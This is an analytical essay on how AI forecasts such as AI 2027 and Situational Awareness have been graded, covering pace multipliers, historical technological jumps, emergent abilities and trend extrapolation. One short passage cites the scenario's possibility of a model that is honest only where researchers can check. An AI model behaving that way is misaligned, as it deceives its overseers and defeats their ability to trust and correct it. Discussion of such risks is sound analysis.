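In February 2026 the authors published their own grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gives each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that the prediction is on schedule, and 0.5 means that reality is moving half as fast. When the real world has reached a level that also appears in the scenario, the calculation is

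pace = time to reach the level in the scenario / time to reach it in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace. The project's own figure was 44%. By the following spring, valuations were close to the $1 trillion in the scenario for April 2026, so this item was roughly on schedule. Official valuations mostly change when a company sells shares, so the measured pace depends a good deal on whether the grading happens just before or just after a sale.

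The other results from February were mixed:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | on schedule = 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Growth in computing power | on schedule = 1 | mostly on pace |
| Uplift in AI software research | on schedule = 1 | well behind |

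The time horizon has two multipliers because the forecasters published a graph with an error. Some paths from their 2025 model reach superhuman coding in March 2027. Actual progress was slightly faster than on a typical path of this kind, but only two thirds as fast as on the path in the graph.

The SWE-bench result depends just as much on the starting point. The authors took 72% as the best score at publication, so the actual gain was 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or 19%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* starts from about 65%, the best score on the public leaderboard, and finds a rise to 75% by July, half the predicted gain. Commenters there pointed out that Anthropic also reported scores for models that make many attempts and pick the best. Those scores rose from 70.3% to 80.2%, about two thirds of the predicted gain.

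Uplift got a very low multiplier for a different reason. The scenario was written before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and it overestimated how much AI was already helping. Someone at the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the project's estimate of uplift for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2 and will be 1.4 a year later, but it actually starts at 1.05 and reaches 1.25. Uplift has grown by exactly as much as she predicted, but measured from her original starting point it has risen by only 0.05 of the expected 0.2, so her multiplier is 25%. The low figure therefore mostly reflects a mistake about the level of uplift in 2025, and is poor evidence that progress was slow.

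To get an overall figure, the authors sorted 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, into categories. The mean pace across all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred to summarise each category first and then combine the categories, so that computing power counted once instead of seven times. This gave between 58% and 66%, which they rounded to about 65%. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

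They made this choice because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it. The choice seems right for a forecast of capabilities, and it made their scenario look worse. Still, the same 15 results can give any figure from 58% to 84%.

The forecasters also went through the story's text and judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. These judgements are looser. They acknowledged that one long passage, about training models to follow a written specification, was already true at publication. In their August 2026 update, they wrote that the story was "basically right" in predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. The version of that update on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the measured gap as about seven months, but the forum copy, *Q2.5 2026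 Timelines Update* (2026), gives it as about four.

### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so at the February pace this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. After adjusting for this with their AI Futures Model, they estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

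In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged, with 75% as the central figure. Some of the rise reflected events, as revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up. But the grading method had also changed. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. It also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing power because there was too little data, and split uplift into separate figures for public and internal models. The change from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up between February and August.

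The AI Futures Project calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this point about 20 months after publication, near the end of 2026. The same arithmetic gives about November 2027 for a 65% pace, but the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, had given 2028 for that pace. So part of the apparent shift came from how the project converted the pace into a date.

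The grading had little influence on the authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it, and relied mainly on the model. Although all three forecasters had seen the same scorecard, their August medians were up to 26 months apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

### Other graders

People outside the project have reached quite different results, partly because they graded at different times. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* found only two predictions that were both numerical and due: the scores on SWE-bench and on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The best OSWorld score was 45%, against a forecast of 65%. The author guessed that these milestones might take twice as long as predicted, and that self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 if the whole scenario slowed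 by the same factor.

Less than three months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that progress was only about a month behind the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on OSWorld at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October. Both scores came from a corrected version of the benchmark, and commenters disputed whether it was as hard as the original. Even so, one or two model releases had changed the estimated delay from a factor of two to a few weeks. A multiplier based on two benchmarks and a few months of data is too unstable to extrapolate over several years.

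An independent tracker divides the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each a status instead of a speed. AI agents collect the evidence, and the maintainer approves every change of status. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Those confirmed, ahead or on track make up 27 of the 53, or 51%. The share rises to 61% if the predictions that are not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded as well.

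These percentages can't be compared with the authors' 65%, because they are shares of predictions, while the 65% measures the pace of events relative to the scenario. If every event in a scenario happened in the right order but a month late, the pace might be 95% while the share on time was zero. The tracker is also not fully independent, since its maintainer checks statuses against the authors' grading where possible.

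The tracker's maintainer noticed that risks were arriving earlier than the scenario's schedule while many capabilities were late, a difference that a single multiplier can't show. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. That report came about a year before early 2027, when Agent-2 has such hacking skills in the scenario. Stretching the whole scenario to fit a 65% pace would have put those skills around the start of 2028.

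Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) isn't a dated story, but it makes enough dated claims for others to grade. A scorecard published two years after the essay covers eight of them:

- On track: AI models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, the growth of effective computing power, and a huge rise in investment.
- Wrong: open-source models falling far behind proprietary ones.
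- Open: AGI by 2027, and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- Too early to grade: an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence giving its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s.

This scorecard has two good rules. The grader reads an ambiguous claim as a careful reader would have in 2024, so he can't reinterpret it favorably in hindsight. He also states in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the "wrong" verdict would return to "open" if open-source models fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Readers still disagreed with that verdict because the best models remain proprietary, as Aschenbrenner expected.

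An earlier review of the same essay, from March 2026, chose a different claim as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. One reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with three months left, wasn't bad. Claude did most of the analysis for the March review, which included grading a prediction about revenue that was partly its own maker's. The two reviews mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how large an error has to be before a prediction counts as wrong, which no one had settled beforehand.

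### The easy chapters came first

Many of the predictions that have come due were easy to get right. A tracker from May 2025 credited *AI 2027* with "100% accuracy", but *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* points out that the items it had resolved were obvious, very general or already true at publication. One was that the better AI agents are expensive.

Even the numerical predictions were not very distinctive. Claude Sonnet models scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2024 and 62.3% in February 2025. A straight line through these two scores reaches about 84% at the end of August 2025, almost the same as the 85% predicted in the scenario. Both figures were too high.

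A commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have expected the scenario's error for 2025 to be much larger than it was. Another sceptic wrote that his expectations only start to diverge from the scenario in 2027, at the point where Agent-2 makes human input to AI research useful but no longer necessary. The 2025 results therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between his view and the scenario's, however accurate the scenario was for that year.

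The person who ran the check replied that nobody else had published predictions for the same measures, so there was nothing to compare the errors with. He wanted someone to write a slower scenario with equally definite numbers. *AI 2027* offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Its early record is already evidence against the view that AI would stall in 2025.

### Grading one's own forecast

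The authors already knew what had happened when they chose the starting points, the categories and the items to drop. They reduced the risk of bias by publishing a spreadsheet of every prediction and by preferring the less flattering average in February. Uplift is harder to grade because nobody can observe it directly. The authors made the prediction and also estimated both the starting point and the outcome.

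The forecasters' largest error in August was about public awareness of AI, and it shows how hard it is to grade forecasts neutrally. They had chosen a survey question to measure awareness, and the answers showed no increase. They wrote that AI nevertheless seemed much more prominent than a year before, and wondered whether they should have picked another measure. A commenter under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more, because the forecasters mostly hear from people who care about AI. One of the forecasters agreed that readers who knew nothing else should also trust the survey more.

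The author also relayed an argument for leaving this item out, which is that public attention doesn't make AI capabilities advance faster. This is a good argument, though it would have been more convincing before the survey results came in. Accepting it would have raised the pace and brought the forecast dates forward.

### The most likely story is usually too fast

The scenario in *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' median forecasts. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still the year he considered most likely and changing it would have been annoying. In July 2025 the authors' medians ranged from about 2028 to 2033.

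The authors therefore expected a pace below 1. If the explosion comes in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, it takes 39 months from publication instead of 27, a pace of 69%. The measured 65% to 75% closely fits Kokotajlo's 2028 median. But if a slow pace doesn't count against the authors because the scenario wasn't their median, a fast pace shouldn't count in their favor. Their actual forecasts were probability distributions, which the multiplier doesn't score.

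Scenarios also tend to predict events too early for a general reason, which commenters under *Checking in on AI-2027* discussed. A step can finish only a little earlier than expected, but it can finish much later. Suppose a scenario has ten consecutive steps, each of which most likely takes one month but takes two on average because of occasional long delays. A writer who gives every step its most likely length will predict a total of ten months. If the step lengths are independent and follow a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, the most likely total is 19 months, and the chance of finishing within ten is less than 1%.

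Lifland replied that the authors had tried to make the whole path plausible, not just to choose the most likely event at each step. This included adding some breakthroughs that were individually unlikely. That reduces the problem, but by an unknown amount.

### Slow now, slow later?

Stretching the calendar assumes that if progress is running at 65% of the scenario's speed today, it will still be running at 65% when AI does much of the research. This can be true even if progress feeds on itself, but only if every part of the process is slower by the same factor.

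As a simple illustration, let x be the amount of progress so far. People add a steady 0.1 units a month, and AI adds 0.1x, so its contribution grows as it improves:

dx/dt = 0.1 + 0.1x

Starting from zero, x reaches 10 after 24 months. There are three ways for reality to be 35% slower:

| What is 35% weaker | Pace measured at the start | Months to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both contributions | 65% | 37 |
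| Only people's | 65% | 28 |
| Only AI's | 100% | 31 |

An early grading can't distinguish the first two cases, and stretching the calendar predicts 37 months in both, which is nine months too late in the second. In the third, the early grading finds no delay, because the world falls behind the scenario only once AI's contribution matters. *Checking in on AI-2027* raises a related worry, that missing a capability threshold might cause delays to build up, but doubts that this had mattered yet, because the scenario has no large speed-up of research in 2025.

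In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Progress on this measure was therefore at about 125% of the scenario's pace, whereas three months earlier they had put the overall pace at 75%. Under their own model, such a large speed-up had a probability of less than 4%. They now expected AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027.

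In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He noted that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the dates dramatically. Even if the pace stays constant, a grading error of ten percentage points, smaller than the differences between the authors' own averages, moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder by several months.

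### Claims without grades

Counting predictions gives each one the same weight, and the easiest to grade tend to be about money, computing power and test scores. In the tracker, nine predictions are not yet testable. In the *Situational Awareness* scorecard, the two claims that are too early to grade are the intelligence explosion and its consequences. The essay's warnings largely depend on these two claims.

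Some of these claims can be graded once enough time has passed, but perhaps not the ones about AI systems' goals. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers can't tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. A commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong. An uneventful year would be expected whether the model was honest or was dishonest only where nobody could check.

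## What past jumps and old long-range forecasts show

Nobody can yet check the claim that AI research will suddenly speed up. But researchers can count past sudden jumps in other technologies, and many forecasts made decades ago can now be compared with what happened.

### Counting jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, covers 38 technological trends, such as the size of ships, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years early the new record came:

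jump = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

If a trend grew exponentially, the same formula works with the logarithms of the records.

One past jump was in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest such temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at 35 K in 1986. A new ceramic reached 93 K in 1987. At the old rate, that 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so it came 140 years early. The record then rose by about 5.7 K a year up to 2015. At that rate, the same gain would have been only nine years early.

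Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Some of the data were so noisy or sparse that a large departure wasn't surprising. Excluding those cases, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had a clear jump of at least a century. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first great pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb.

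### From counts to a base rate

For each trend, AI Impacts divided the number of clear jumps of a century's worth of progress by the years of data. The average across trends was 0.001 jumps a year, which gives a trend a 0.3% chance of such a jump within three years and a 1% chance within ten. Three years without such a jump would therefore be very weak evidence against that rate.

Other ways of averaging the same data give very different rates. Pooling the years across all the trends gives about 0.02% a year, largely because some trends include thousands of years with few records. Counting by data point gives 1.4%, the share of new records that were clear century-sized jumps. If an AI measure gets ten new data points a year, that rate implies a 13% chance of a jump each year. The yearly rate is probably too low for a field that moves as fast as AI, and the rate per data point is probably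 too high, since each new AI model is a small step compared with a new kind of ship.

The estimated frequency of jumps also depends on which trends are chosen. AI Impacts looked for cases where someone suspected a jump, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a jump, 12 of them big. He guessed that about a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. The technologies that jumped took 88 years on average to do so, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that jump at some point, and about 0.1% for technologies in general.

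That matches AI Impacts' figure, but Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. For AI he raised the estimate to a 30% chance that the technology jumps at all and, if it does, a 2% chance each year. He said he had no principled way of choosing these numbers. He also noted that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research. They may therefore not cover a runaway speed-up, which would begin when humans no longer did that work.

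In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged that a particular large jump is quite unlikely by default. It found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

A jump in at least one of many trends is more likely than a jump in any particular one. A commenter on Sempere's post argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. If there were 50 such abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump would be about 5% per year.

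### Ten years is a very long time in AI

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes fast-growing trends look smooth. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so the ten-year jump that AI Impacts looks for would take 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. The time horizon could rise from 40 hours to 320 hours overnight and be only one year ahead of the trend, far too little for AI Impacts to count.

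Another commenter under Sempere's post made a similar calculation for money. If a government had secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, the project would have been just under four years ahead at the rate computing budgets were growing.

AI Impacts looked for jumps in two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, and found none equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. In image recognition, AlexNet in 2012 was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. These results are reassuring about billionfold leaps but not about eightfold ones.

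### The metric decides what counts as a jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several inventions that were a jump on one measure and not on another. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 sped up a 140-character message by about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But sending 98 words took 16 hours, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a jump of about 7,000 years, but it isn't clear that they made explosions cheaper. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

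The assumed shape of the trend matters as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

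Jumps were most common in trends for single product features, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for other trends. One likely reason is that engineers can push a single feature to an extreme by giving up something else. The German gun that shelled Paris in 1918 fired about 25 times higher than any earlier gun on record, but it was inaccurate and carried a small shell. If AI is similar, performance on narrow benchmarks should jump more often than overall usefulness.

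Anyone watching the right trends could have foreseen some jumps. When planes first crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile can't fly that far without flying very fast, so someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted the jump.

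Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

### Forecasts from decades ago

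In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from the record of forecasts made at least ten years in advance, though old forecasts should be a more direct test of whether people can predict that far ahead.

Many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time may have been badly overconfident or appropriately unsure. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it is impossible to tell hard predictions from easy ones. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard,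 since even the people who ran the best-known studies apparently never checked their own forecasts.

Some forecasters did better than others, but the studies weren't designed to show why. It's also unclear how far results about population or fuel efficiency apply to other kinds of forecast.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts and found its scoring unreliable too. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. The study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, even though the forecast was nearly right for 1990.

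A later study avoids most of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whose borders would change. These are the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
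|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always state the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists did very well, especially as they spent only about a minute on each country. They gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other people, though both groups beat the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

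Only 15 nuclear specialists took part, and the successes came from just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested weapons in the same month. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually gifted. To give the forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and his colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects where 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. This again excluded most rare events.

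Nuclear war was the exception. In 1997 the specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others gave it 18%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for the next century, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had forecast better didn't help settle the longer-term risk. If war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and his colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a war was 28%.

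People who score the predictions of famous futurists disagree even about the same person. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked a list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An admirer had said 86% of them were correct, but Luu found 7% correct. He blames Kurzweil's habit of extending exponential curves without looking at what caused them. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky had also asked the research group Arb to score three science fiction writers, mostly on predictions at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about 35%.

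Karnofsky concludes that people can say something useful about the distant future, and that careful forecasts of AI deserve more trust than casual remarks by novelists. But a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, mostly because Caplan bet on very conservative outcomes.

### Emergent abilities

In AI, the argument about jumps has centred on "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could therefore predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct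 answers to arithmetic problems, the models improved smoothly with size.

A task with ten steps shows how this happens. Suppose a model must get every step right, its mistakes are independent, and it can't correct them. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 75% | 6% |
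| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Each new model in the table is five points better at single steps than the one before. Someone who saw only the completion rates of the first three models, and expected the latest gain of five points to repeat, would predict 26% for the last model, but the actual rate is 60%. Extending the log-odds of the completion rate gives about 50%, and tracking single-step performance gives the right answer.

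So a jump can be both real and predictable. Many tasks outside the laboratory are also all-or-nothing. One false step invalidates a proof, and a hacker who gets through nine of ten defences may not reach the data. Giving partial credit helps forecast when a model will succeed, but the success is still just as sudden for the people it affects.

The commenters under Sempere's post similarly disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump. One considered it a continuation of the trend because it predicted text about as well as expected for its size. Another agreed that it probably wasn't a jump, but pointed out that a model can be on trend at predicting text and still jump ahead at reasoning or writing code. A third thought trend charts were irrelevant because steady progress can still lead to disaster, as progress in European shipbuilding did for the Aztecs.

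Breaking a task into steps helps forecasters predict a jump only if they know the steps and can test each one separately. They can do this for long arithmetic, but for automating AI research they would have to guess which abilities are needed. If they missed one because nobody had thought to measure it, the jump could come earlier or later than they predicted.

### FrontierMath and Mythos

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%, a bigger gain than in all of 2025. On the log-odds scale, the jump was about 3.5 times as large as the 2025 gain, or about 2.3 times as large using Epoch AI's lower score for o3.

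AI Impacts' method can't convert this jump into years of progress because FrontierMath was only weeks old and had no earlier trend. There was some warning from other tests, since OpenAI's o1, released three months before, had already done far better than earlier models on competition mathematics. The AI Digest respondents who answered before the announcement had foreseen most of the gain, but o3 achieved it about a year earlier than they expected. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, so a forecaster following only that benchmark would have seen a large but far less dramatic gain.

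Hacking ability had been tracked for much longer before it jumped. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests without causing a disaster. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice.

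A seven-month jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If hacking ability had been doubling every four months, the jump would amount to a factor of about 3.4. A forecaster who followed the trend would have expected this level around November 2026, but it was reached in April.

Many signs had pointed to something like this. The British government's AI Security Institute had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it called the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points to sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Respondents had also underestimated results on the hacking test more than on any other AI Digest benchmark. Tracking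 had shown that hacking ability was improving, but people who planned around the trend had seven months less to repair their software than they expected.

Whether anyone could have predicted the lead depends on what caused it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Mythos stayed on trend, given its greater size and the time since earlier models. He thinks the break from the past was that companies could again make models much larger. If he is right, the most useful warning would have been information about the size of the next models, but Costa's audit found that companies publish little of it.

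## Extrapolating a trend whose speed may change

When Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, forecasters had to decide whether AI hacking ability would now grow faster or had made a one-time jump. Anyone who extends a trend makes a similar choice. Forecasters using the simplest methods make it when they choose the shape of a curve. Those using structural models try to derive the answer from causes, above all from how much AI contributes to its own development.

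### Three curves that start alike

Suppose the time horizon takes four months to double. Each later doubling may take as long as the one before, 10% less time, or 10% more.

| | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings | 8 months | 7.6 months | 8.4 months |
| Ten doublings | 40 months | 26 months | 64 months |
| Growth in one year | 8-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold |
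| Growth in two years | 64-fold | 415-fold | 30-fold |
| Growth in three years | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 107-fold |

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months. When d is less than 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − d), however large n is. With T = 4 and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

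After a year, the accelerating curve is about 30% above the constant one, and the slowing curve is 16% below it. Errors in the human task times alone could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a year of measurements provides little evidence about which curve is right. The difference is obvious by the third year, but by then a forecast is no longer much use.

Measured doubling times have been getting shorter. Greenblatt put them at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, and METR's November 2026 figure was about 110 days. This pattern could come from a steadily shrinking doubling time, or from one or two lasting increases in pace with a constant doubling time before and after each. In the second case, there would be no reason to expect another increase.

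### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

*AI 2027* bases its scenario partly on a model of when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon and gives 45% weight to an accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9).

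In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in a critique that the date when this curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on what AI can do now. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the date is 45 months away whether current systems can manage tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as exactly known, although few other numbers in the model mattered as much. Even their "exponential" option accelerated, because they added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve. Titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated.

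The forecasters addressed the nanosecond starting horizon in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They said the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which moves the whole curve to the right.

Their main argument for acceleration is that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if a finite amount of computing power and software progress can make AI better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon is defined by how long tasks take people. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a thousand-year project should need to learn little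 more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

This is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate if AI gets that good, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would start. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own coding experience. Comparing jumps from one hour to four hours with jumps from one week to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing jumps from one week to four weeks with jumps from one year to four years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve becomes infinite after 57 months with a d of 0.93 and after 13 months with a d of 0.7. Lifland called this weak evidence but said there was little better.

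The forecasters accepted the criticism on other points. Much of the poor fit to the past came from a bug in how the model calculated the research speed-up, and fixing it delayed the median arrival by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected model fits past horizons better, but the forecasters admitted this was luck, since they hadn't checked before publishing.

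### Testing a method on the past

A backtest would have found the bug earlier. The forecaster picks a past date, gives the method only the data available then, and compares its predictions with what followed. She repeats this from several later dates. She must use the figures published at the time, because METR has since revised many time horizons.

For example, consider someone forecasting in August 2025, just after METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. For November 2026, 15 months later, three simple methods predict:

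- about 10 hours, if the long-run doubling time of 210 days returns;
- about 24 hours, if the 2025 doubling time of 135 days continues;
- about 35 hours, if the doubling time starts at 135 days and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

METR's figure for recent models was about 40 hours, which the long-run rate predicted poorly. The accelerating curve came closest, but its prediction was less than 1.5 times that of the constant 2025 rate, and METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime. This one test is therefore not enough to choose between those two forecasts.

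Published forecasts are better evidence because hindsight can't influence them. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd listed what a "continuation of trend" would mean for AI by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) checked these figures in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that they had underestimated progress. He found that experts had too, and superforecasters even more so, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, when these leaders said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. Trend extrapolation has therefore tended to underestimate progress since early 2025, but that is a single period in which the pace rose.

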